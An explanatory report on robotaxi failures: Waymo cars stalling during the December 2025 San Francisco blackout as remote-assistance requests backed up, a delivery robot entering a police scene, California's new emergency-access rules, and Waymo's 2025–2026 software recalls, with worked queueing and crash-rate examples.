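A fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis there, and some of them stopped at the dark junctions and stayed, often with their hazard lights blinking. Their software had sent a request to remote assistance and was keeping the cars still until a person replied. Waiting like this would have been the right response for a single Cruise taxi with a woman underneath it. During the power cut, so many Waymo cars needed a reply at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars made the traffic jams worse.

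### 829 cars and 1,593 long stops

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's blog post of 23 December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before the car crosses.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service.

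| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume and replies slow down |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and tries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

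Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that, under the CPUC's definition, required outside help to end. Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), for example, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car.

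These figures are not enough to calculate how often a dark signal caused a long stop. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as a congested merge, but did not give a breakdown. If all of them had happened at dark signals, the rate would be about one long stop for every four or five crossings, so the true rate is lower. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

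In the first days, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* still gave that explanation in March. Waymo, which has the logs, blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections in its filing.

### Why the queue kept growing

An invented example shows how a backlog like this builds up. Ten assistants can each handle two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On an ordinary evening, 15 requests arrive each minute and the cars get a prompt reply. Then the lights go out in several districts and 30 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by ten cars a minute, and each new request has to wait for all those ahead of it.

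| Minutes after the lights go out | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |

The assistants work as fast as on any other evening, and no car has a fault.

Data from ordinary evenings would give the company little warning. If requests arrived independently at an average of 15 a minute, a minute with 30 or more would occur by chance about once every 40 hours, and the assistants would soon catch up. Twenty such minutes in a row would practically never occur by chance. A power cut produces such a run because all the extra requests have the same cause. Engineers who plan staffing by multiplying one car's average demand by the number of cars will miss this risk.

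The queue also takes a long time to clear. If requests fall back to 15 a minute after 20 minutes, the queue shrinks by only five cars a minute, so clearing the 200 cars waiting takes another 40 minutes. If requests keep arriving at 30 a minute but the company doubles its staff after 20 minutes, the queue clears in another 20. Doubling the staff after five minutes would clear it in another five. Halving the number of requests from the start would prevent the queue from forming.

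Unlike this queue, a real one cannot outgrow the fleet, because a waiting car sends no new requests. This is partly offset because a stationary car blocks the cars behind it, and their software may then request help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests strictly in order, they may release a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for a reply. Smith argues that companies need better ways to sort and assign requests, and may have to release certain cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a form of triage.

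Waymo's actual staffing is unclear. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, while CBS News says about 70 are available at any given time. Seventy people who each work 40 hours a week can keep only about 17 on duty around the clock, or one for every 180 cars, while 70 on duty would mean one for every 43. The second reading is more plausible for a fleet of this size. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called the hearing, objected to relying on people in the Philippines in a local emergency, but moving all the assistants to San Francisco would not have shortened the queue.

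### Fifty-three minutes on hold

Fire crews and dispatchers needed Waymo to move particular cars and could not wait for the backlog to clear. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day and was once on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie then reached Waymo's executives almost at once.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which was meant to help when a car got stuck. These delays came just when hundreds of cars were having trouble. A backup is likely to fail along with the main system if both rely on the same staff.

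SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), the fire department's deputy chief of operations describes a Waymo that entered an area it should have avoided, so a firefighter had to go and deal with it. Waymo had told the CPUC in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026). The number is small as a share of 829 cars, but a single car can block an ambulance if it stops in the wrong place.

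The cars were only one cause of the gridlock. Police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, the city's rail services cut back, and the emergency department advised people to stay at home. Human drivers were stuck too, but an officer could wave them out of the way, whereas moving a driverless car meant first phoning the company that ran it.

### Planned for one car at a time

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals and written a rule for them. It says it introduced the confirmation check out of caution early in its deployment, and that the check worked in smaller outages. The check makes sense for one car, because misjudging a dark junction can kill somebody, while waiting half a minute does little harm. Waymo's planning evidently did not allow for hundreds of cars needing the check on the same evening. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy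 Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, says that this was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time.

Koopman told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have problems. The company's own timeline supports him. Waymo knew by about 3 p.m. that the outage had reached its facilities, and it kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged.

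According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo explained that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the utility's forecasts for restoring power proved too optimistic. Both are good reasons not to cancel trips under way, but Waymo could have finished those trips and refused new ones. Cars sent home early would have had fewer dark junctions to cross and fewer stationary cars to get past.

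Smith's main objection is that SAE International defines a minimal risk condition so loosely that a car stopped in a live traffic lane can qualify. He has argued for four years that the definition should set a minimum standard. He thinks a system belongs at Level 4 if, while waiting for assistance, it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If the car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. A Level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. Smith's proposal would therefore give companies a strong reason to make waiting cars get out of the way.

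Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the blackout. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. He assumes that the cars lost their connections, which Waymo does not mention. But he has a point about the confirmation check, because the queue is shorter when cars can make some crossings without a human reply.

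### A repair for dark signals

Waymo's fix follows the same logic. By late January, it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights.

In the invented example, the alert helps the company react after five minutes instead of twenty, and the regional marking keeps most requests out of the queue. The marking helps much more because it works however many cars are on the road, but it also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic. Waymo says its cars confidently recognise inactive signals in most contexts, but it has not published how often the assistants' replies prevented a mistake. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge how much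 crossing without a reply reduces safety.

The marking also covers only one cause. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large San Francisco park, according to *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Information about dark signals could not have prevented this. Lurie took the matter up with the state, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

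An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut communications at once. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and too few retrieval crews. Koopman suggests disaster drills at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part. A drill could expose problems that tests of a single car would never reveal, such as having the same staff answer the hotline and assist the cars.

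### A delivery robot at a police operation

A single waiting robot can also cause trouble if it waits in the wrong place. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when Dot, a small DoorDash delivery robot, drove into the scene. Geo News (2026), relaying the local station 12 News, reports that the police had set up a clear perimeter and that the robot kept going despite several warnings. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) adds that officers had fired flash-bang explosives at the window of a home and ordered the robot to turn around. The police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot.

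A DoorDash spokesperson defended the robot, saying that it had "stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene". This may well be correct if "safely" means without hitting anyone, since neither report mentions Dot touching anybody. The hospital cart's log was accurate in the same narrow sense when it recorded a trip past a patient on the floor as successful.

A human courier would have turned back at the first shout, without needing to understand what the police were doing. An officer's order is a reason to leave even if the path ahead is clear, and there is no evidence in the reports that Dot's software could recognise one. A courier would also have realised that standing still inside a police perimeter is a problem, because officers have to keep track of anything that might get in their way or need rescuing. She would have hurried out, but if a robot is programmed to treat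 stopping as safe and delay as the only drawback, nothing in that programming would make it leave a siege faster than a blocked driveway.

If robots obeyed shouted orders, anybody could send one down an alley and steal the food. Officers therefore need a way to give commands that the operator or the robot can verify. They can telephone the operator, but that is slow. A code or a button on the robot that works only for emergency services would be faster, but an officer would have to approach the robot to use it, which is dangerous during an armed standoff.

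Stopping can also obstruct people on an ordinary pavement. If a robot 70 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide, it leaves 40 centimetres on each side, which is enough for a pedestrian to squeeze past but too narrow for a wheelchair. If it stops against the edge instead, it leaves 80 centimetres on one side, which is enough for a typical wheelchair. Stopping on a kerb ramp is worse, because the robot may block a wheelchair user's only way off the road as the traffic light changes. A robot that measures safety by its distance from people would register no danger if it kept a metre away from her. Its designers have to mark ramps and narrow stretches as places where it must not wait, and have it leave them before it requests help.

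### What California now requires

In 2024, a year before the blackout, California passed a law on emergency access to driverless vehicles, but its main requirements took effect only on 1 July 2026. FindLaw reproduces the text, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code. Digital Policy Alert confirms that the matching rules of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took effect the same day.

| What the company must do | Time limit | What has no time limit |
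|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials on a dedicated telephone line | 30 seconds | Moving the vehicle |
| Connect an official near the vehicle to a remote operator by voice | 30 seconds | Moving the vehicle |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after an official's message | 2 minutes | Emptying the area |

The 53-minute wait in December was more than a hundred times the new limit. The person who answers must also know the status of the vehicles and be able to immobilise one, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If a vehicle has controls for somebody on the spot, police and firefighters must get access to them and training in using them. These requirements address the San Francisco fire department's complaint at the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even when firefighters get through to them.

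An order to clear an area is known in the law as an "emergency geofencing message". An official can identify the area by address, junction or coordinates, and must state how long the order will last. At the March hearing, Waymo would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software. Since July, it has had to act on emergency geofencing messages.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that vehicles inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and a company may lose part or all of its permit for violations. The two-minute limit, however, applies to the company's instruction to its fleet. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the department changed its definition of the area to match this statutory duty after commenters objected that the draft went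 further than the statute.

A two-minute instruction should work well around a single house fire, where most cars are still outside the area and can take another street. It would work less well during a blackout. An order covering a third of San Francisco would send hundreds of cars towards the same exits through streets that are already full, and cars boxed in by traffic could not leave. Officials would probably do better to clear small areas around fires, hospitals and ambulance routes.

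The California law would not have helped the police in Chandler, Arizona. It also applies to autonomous vehicles on public roads, so a robot that keeps to the pavement might not be covered even in California.

### Enough people on a bad day

The 30-second rule covers calls from officials and sets no limit on how long a car may wait for a reply from its own company. In a blackout, a company could meet the rule by moving assistants from helping cars to answering phones. This would get more fire crews an answer but leave more stopped cars in their way. The DMV's summary of its new rules lists training, licensing and permit requirements for remote staff, but no minimum number of assistants per car.

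The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a state bill that would go further. It would require companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, to send technicians to the scene, and to notify local authorities of any fleetwide emergency. The bill had passed the state Senate by 27 votes to 9. The committee considered these duties reasonable on their face but warned that the definition of a fleetwide emergency was too broad. It would cover an event that affected only several cars, so officials could receive so many notices about minor incidents that they had less time for other matters.

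Requiring immediate replies is also expensive. In the invented example, the company needs five more assistants just to stop the queue from growing, and they would have nothing to do on most evenings. Sharing assistants among cities reduces the cost, since San Francisco and Phoenix rarely lose power on the same night. But then a blackout in one city could slow replies in all the others. A company can also train other employees to help in emergencies, or design the software to need fewer replies. The last option is the cheapest, so regulators should ask for evidence that a company has removed only the requests that don't make the cars safer.

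Koopman and Cummings want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to the Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This makes sense because the risk grows faster than the fleet. Ten stalled cars spread over a city are a nuisance, but a thousand can close its main roads. California's new rules let the DMV restrict fleet size when public safety requires it, and companies must report immobilised vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires applicants to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that covers operational safety as well as the vehicle. A demanding regulator could use that requirement to ask how many cars may need help at once.

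Waymo's most recent expansion shows how two agencies can both leave such a question unaddressed. The DMV approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. When the CPUC reviewed the company's passenger safety plan in 2026, San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing San Francisco as an example. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the protest out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. CPUC staff had asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and they approved the plan on 14 August. Since July, the DMV has been unable to approve a further expansion unless the company certifies that it complies with the emergency-access law, but that law does not cover the cars' own queue either.

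### Waiting somewhere else

Designers can also limit the harm from a long queue by changing where a robot waits. Waymo's cars held their position until an assistant replied, so a longer queue kept them in the junction for longer. If no reply arrives within a minute, the software could instead have the car turn into a side street or pull up at the kerb, and wait there.

In the invented example, 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, but only 30 asked for help within the last minute. With a one-minute deadline, the other 170 would already have left the junction or be trying to. The assistants would have as much work and passengers would still be late, but ambulances would be much more likely to get through. Some cars would find no free space at the kerb, and others would be stuck behind traffic, so the deadline works best if it takes effect before the streets fill up.

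The deadline should not apply after a possible collision with a person, as the Cruise crash showed. A car that has hit nothing and is stopped at a dark traffic light has much less reason to stay put. The software should therefore apply the deadline only when it can rule out a collision. Otherwise, the car should stay still and its request for help should go to the front of the queue.

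## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars caused trouble by standing still. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five safety recalls because its cars had driven on when they should have stopped or stayed away. The recalls concern four situations that most learner drivers hear about: school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand.

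A US recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA describing a safety defect in a product and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and sends them new software over the air, so a recall doesn't take them off the road. The vehicle numbers below count every car with the affected software, not only those that made the mistake.

| Situation | Recall | Vehicles | First reported event | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
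| Stopped school bus | 25E084 | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded road | 26E026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter limits on where and when cars drive, the same day |
| Closed freeway lane | 26E035 | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lane, after the repair | 26E086 | 4,488 | October 2026 | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
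| Police hand signals | 26E087 | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | New software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

### A school bus with its stop arm out

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. The affected Waymo cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted.

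Waymo traced the mistake to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and direct it to move. The feature had not caused this before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

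The car had stopped for the bus, so the software had evidently recognised it. But the software had no rule for whether staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification. It had no effect until engineers changed another part of the program.

The repair made the cars prioritize staying still. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, while the new software was still reaching the fleet. Schools counted more violations, with 19 documented by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's public schools, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The totals may differ because Waymo counted only citations it had traced to this one cause. In one Austin case, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed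 in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to a district statement quoted by GovTech.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In November 2026 it opened a second one, called a recall query, into whether the repair had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found most of the incidents had occurred after the repair date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

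Both statements can be true. If the later incidents fall mostly between November 2025 and March 2026, the repair failed at first, but newer software may have worked. However, a car is cited only if a police officer or a camera catches it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since March and how many they have passed. Waymo could probably work this out from its recordings.

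### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for water too deep to drive through. Waymo doesn't explain why the road's speed matters. One likely reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through. A camera or laser scanner also cannot easily measure the water's depth, because the surface hides the road.

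Slowing down is a sensible compromise for many uncertain hazards, such as a pothole, which does less damage to a car at 15 mph than at 40. But deep water can carry off a car at any speed, so slowing down left most of the danger of driving on and added some of the danger of stopping. Once the software had detected water that might be impassable, the useful choices were to stop, turn round or ask a remote assistant to look.

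Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to supply a remedy and describe it in an amended report.

Restrictions of this kind depend on somebody predicting the flood. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a car that meets such a flood could repeat the mistake unless Waymo has changed what the software does when it detects deep water. Waymo suspended its entire Bay Area service during heavy rain on 18 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The suspension protected passengers, but it doesn't show that the cars can now handle a flood, because they were out of service.

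### Between the cones

Two successive repairs failed to keep Waymo's cars out of freeway roadworks. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned roadworks. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks.

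Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge, which fits the first cause. A closed lane has no traffic, so it scores best on several of the measures a planner uses. If the software treats a merging truck as a serious hazard and a line of cones as a minor one, it may rate the closed lane as the safest way out.

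The cars in Phoenix had missed a sign, so giving them better information about planned closures was a reasonable fix. That information could do little to stop a car from moving into a closed lane to get away from other traffic.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and prepared a much broader repair. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Apart from the car's software, Waymo improved how it identified planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts this in July.

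Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes Waymo's new filing. On 6 November Waymo changed the operational design domain again so that the cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three cars drove into stretches that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

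The June filing lists 13 entries in 38 days, and the November filing lists 11 in 40 days. The fleet grew in between, and Waymo expanded its service area in California in August, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without the mileage, but the June repair left a serious problem whether or not the rate fell.

### California closes its freeways

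California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. It cited three cars that had driven into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

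It is unclear whether these were the three cars of 9 November. KQED dates the Burlingame entry to the week beginning 9 November, but an Associated Press report, published in The Straits Times as *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, dates it to 5 November. If the AP is right, groups of three cars entered closed lanes twice within a week.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company also suspended freeway driving in its other markets but kept its service on ordinary streets. Engadget points out that losing the freeways could make rides longer and change fares. Longer trips on city streets also take cars past more pedestrians and junctions, so the ban creates risks too. It still seems justified, because a road worker on foot has almost no protection against a car at freeway speed, and Waymo had already tried new information,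 new software and new limits.

### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies, and the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obscured the officer.

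Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, probably about the same collision, although the published copy omits the day. The reported collision happened in Austin at about ten in the morning. An officer had directed the other driver into the junction, and the Waymo was moving at 8 mph. The report lists no injuries, but tow trucks took both cars away.

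Cruise's software had lost track of a woman once its sensors could no longer follow her, and here the software lost track of an instruction. An officer's order to stop still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer, so the software has to store the order separately from its current view of the officer. It also needs a rule for when to cancel the order, because the officer may wave the car on, hand over to a colleague, or finish the shift and walk away. If the officer walks away, a car that waits for a wave will stay stopped until a remote assistant intervenes.

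Waymo took about six months to complete this repair, whereas its restrictions for floods took a few hours. It could not easily have used restrictions here, because an officer may step into any junction after a crash or a signal failure.

The update reached the last cars on 6 November, so it is too early to judge whether it works. That same day, a Waymo car on a San Francisco highway tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The police were giving much the same order as the officer at the junction, but on a highway and without a hand signal. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, treats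 both incidents as failures to follow human instructions that override the usual rules of the road.

### Repair by data, by rule and by boundary

When software fails to recognise something, engineers can train it on more examples. For roadworks, they collect recordings, mark the cones, signs and workers in each, retrain the network, and test it on recordings it was not trained on. This is difficult when the events are rare. Thirteen entries into closed lanes provide at most 13 recordings of the mistake, seven of them from one day in one region.

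Engineers can use simulation to turn one recording into many different scenes. They load the recording into a program that reproduces the road, the traffic and what the sensors would detect. They might then move traffic cones further apart, add a truck in the next lane, or change day to night. If they vary six features and give each five settings, they get 15,625 scenes. The simulated car drives through all of them without endangering anybody, and the engineers examine the scenes in which it fails.

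The same method can estimate how often a rare failure would happen on real roads. In an invented example, traffic squeezes a car towards a coned-off lane once every 2 million freeway miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 of these encounters, and the car enters the closed lane in 50 of them (0.5%). On real roads, it would therefore enter a closed lane once every 400 million miles on average. Measuring a rate that low by driving would take billions of miles.

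The estimate is accurate only if its inputs are. If traffic squeezes cars towards the cones ten times as often as assumed, the actual rate is ten times as high. The simulated truck must also move as a real truck would, and the simulated water must reflect laser light as real water does. Most importantly, an engineer must have thought to include the event. None of the 15,625 scenes contains a patrol car weaving across the lanes unless an engineer made that one of the features.

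A new rule is more suitable when the software recognises a situation but handles it wrongly. Waymo's school-bus repair is an example, since it changed which of two considerations takes priority. Rules are quick to write, and their effects are fairly easy to check. But a rule can conflict with other rules, as McCarthy's qualification problem suggests. A car that always stays still for a school bus needs an exception if a police officer waves it past, and perhaps another if the car is blocking an ambulance.

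Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest repair and needs the least understanding of the cause. A total ban on freeway driving prevents every freeway failure, including ones that nobody has discovered. A partial ban depends on accurate information about where the cars should not drive. Waymo's limits of 6 November were meant to reduce exposure to closures, but the three entries on 9 November show that they did not eliminate it. According to Infobae, the cars rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, which sudden changes to a road can make wrong. A road crew may start early, move its cones or never report the closure.

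### Why the next variant gets through

A repair removes the cause that engineers have found, but the same mistake can have several causes. A car might pass a stopped school bus because its software directs it to clear the way, because a passing van hides the stop arm, or because the map wrongly shows a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Waymo repaired the first of these. NHTSA is now trying to identify the causes of the later incidents, and the NTSB is investigating separately.

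Testing has the same bias. Engineers naturally check a repair against the events that prompted it, as Uber and Cruise did after their crashes, and then against variations of those events. Passing those tests reveals little about how the software will handle a scene with different features.

Waymo's engineers also have to limit false alarms, as Uber's did. If the software treated any orange object as the start of a construction zone, cars would brake sharply at 65 mph for a stray cone or a truck carrying traffic barrels. With a less sensitive setting, the cars may miss some unusual closures.

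How many situations a repair covers also depends on how broadly the engineers describe the failure. The rule "Stay still for a school bus with its stop arm out" is precise and easy to test, but it helps only with school buses. A broader rule, "Do not move off until there is evidence that the reason for stopping has ended," would cover the bus, the hidden officer and the woman under the Cruise taxi. It would also leave more cars waiting for remote assistance, as in the blackout, so it is practical only if the company limits it to dangerous situations or can answer the extra requests promptly.

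### What the crash record shows

In its defence, Waymo currently claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. This is an advertising figure, and the company controls the cars, the data and the analysis, but better evidence exists.

In 2025, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that compared crashes involving Waymo's cars with those involving human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They built the human comparison from police records and mileage in the same areas, and adjusted it for the streets where Waymo's cars drove most. They also corrected for injury crashes that people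 didn't report to the police.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Chance or a modest error in the corrections could not explain differences this large. The serious-injury figure is the least precise because such crashes are rare.

The authors' employer has a stake in the result, so independent teams should repeat the analysis. They can repeat part of it, because the raw crash reports are public. A separate analysis of federal data, in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

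The human average also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. That average is a fair comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but it is less useful for a careful driver in a new car who wants to know whether taking a robotaxi home is safer than driving.

Two limits matter most for the recalls. The data end eight months before the first known school-bus case, and they compare driving only on ordinary streets. Waymo's freeway service began later in 2025, so no analysis of those 56.7 million miles could have shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway lane.

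### A good average with strange failures in it

Robotaxis can be safer than human drivers overall and still make mistakes that few sober drivers would make. People crash mainly because they speed, drink, look at their phones or misjudge a gap, and a robotaxi avoids most of that. Its mistakes come disproportionately from situations its designers did not provide for. These situations make up a small share of miles driven, so mistakes in them barely affect average safety unless they are very harmful.

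Many of the mistakes that led to the recalls also harmed nobody. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury rate, but counting such violations can reveal the danger before anybody is hurt.

Fleet growth also makes repairs seem to achieve little. Suppose that ten common layouts account for 80% of freeway closures and hundreds of odd ones for the rest. A repair that handles the ten common layouts perfectly cuts entries per mile by 80%. If the fleet then drives five times as far, it produces as many entries as before, all of them in odd layouts. The Los Angeles Times found a similar pattern in crashes, which tripled in Los Angeles last year as Waymo put more cars on the road, even though the rate per mile was falling.

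Injuries can also fall overall while rising for one group. Suppose human drivers on some set of roads injure 100 people a year, one of them a road worker, and the robotaxis that replace them injure 20, five of them road workers. Total injuries fall by 80%, but road workers are five times as likely to be hurt. This is why a regulator can accept Waymo's overall record and still close freeways to its cars.

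Shared software also makes the mistakes cluster. If one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next will probably read them correctly. But a work crew that has just dodged a Waymo car has good reason to expect another, because the cars run the same program. Seven of them entered closed lanes on a single day in May for this reason.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles before its record shows anything about its death rate. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n* deaths per mile, with 95% confidence. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with a true rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less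 than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a death.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet must drive

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If each of the 4,488 cars in the November recalls drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need about 15 months.

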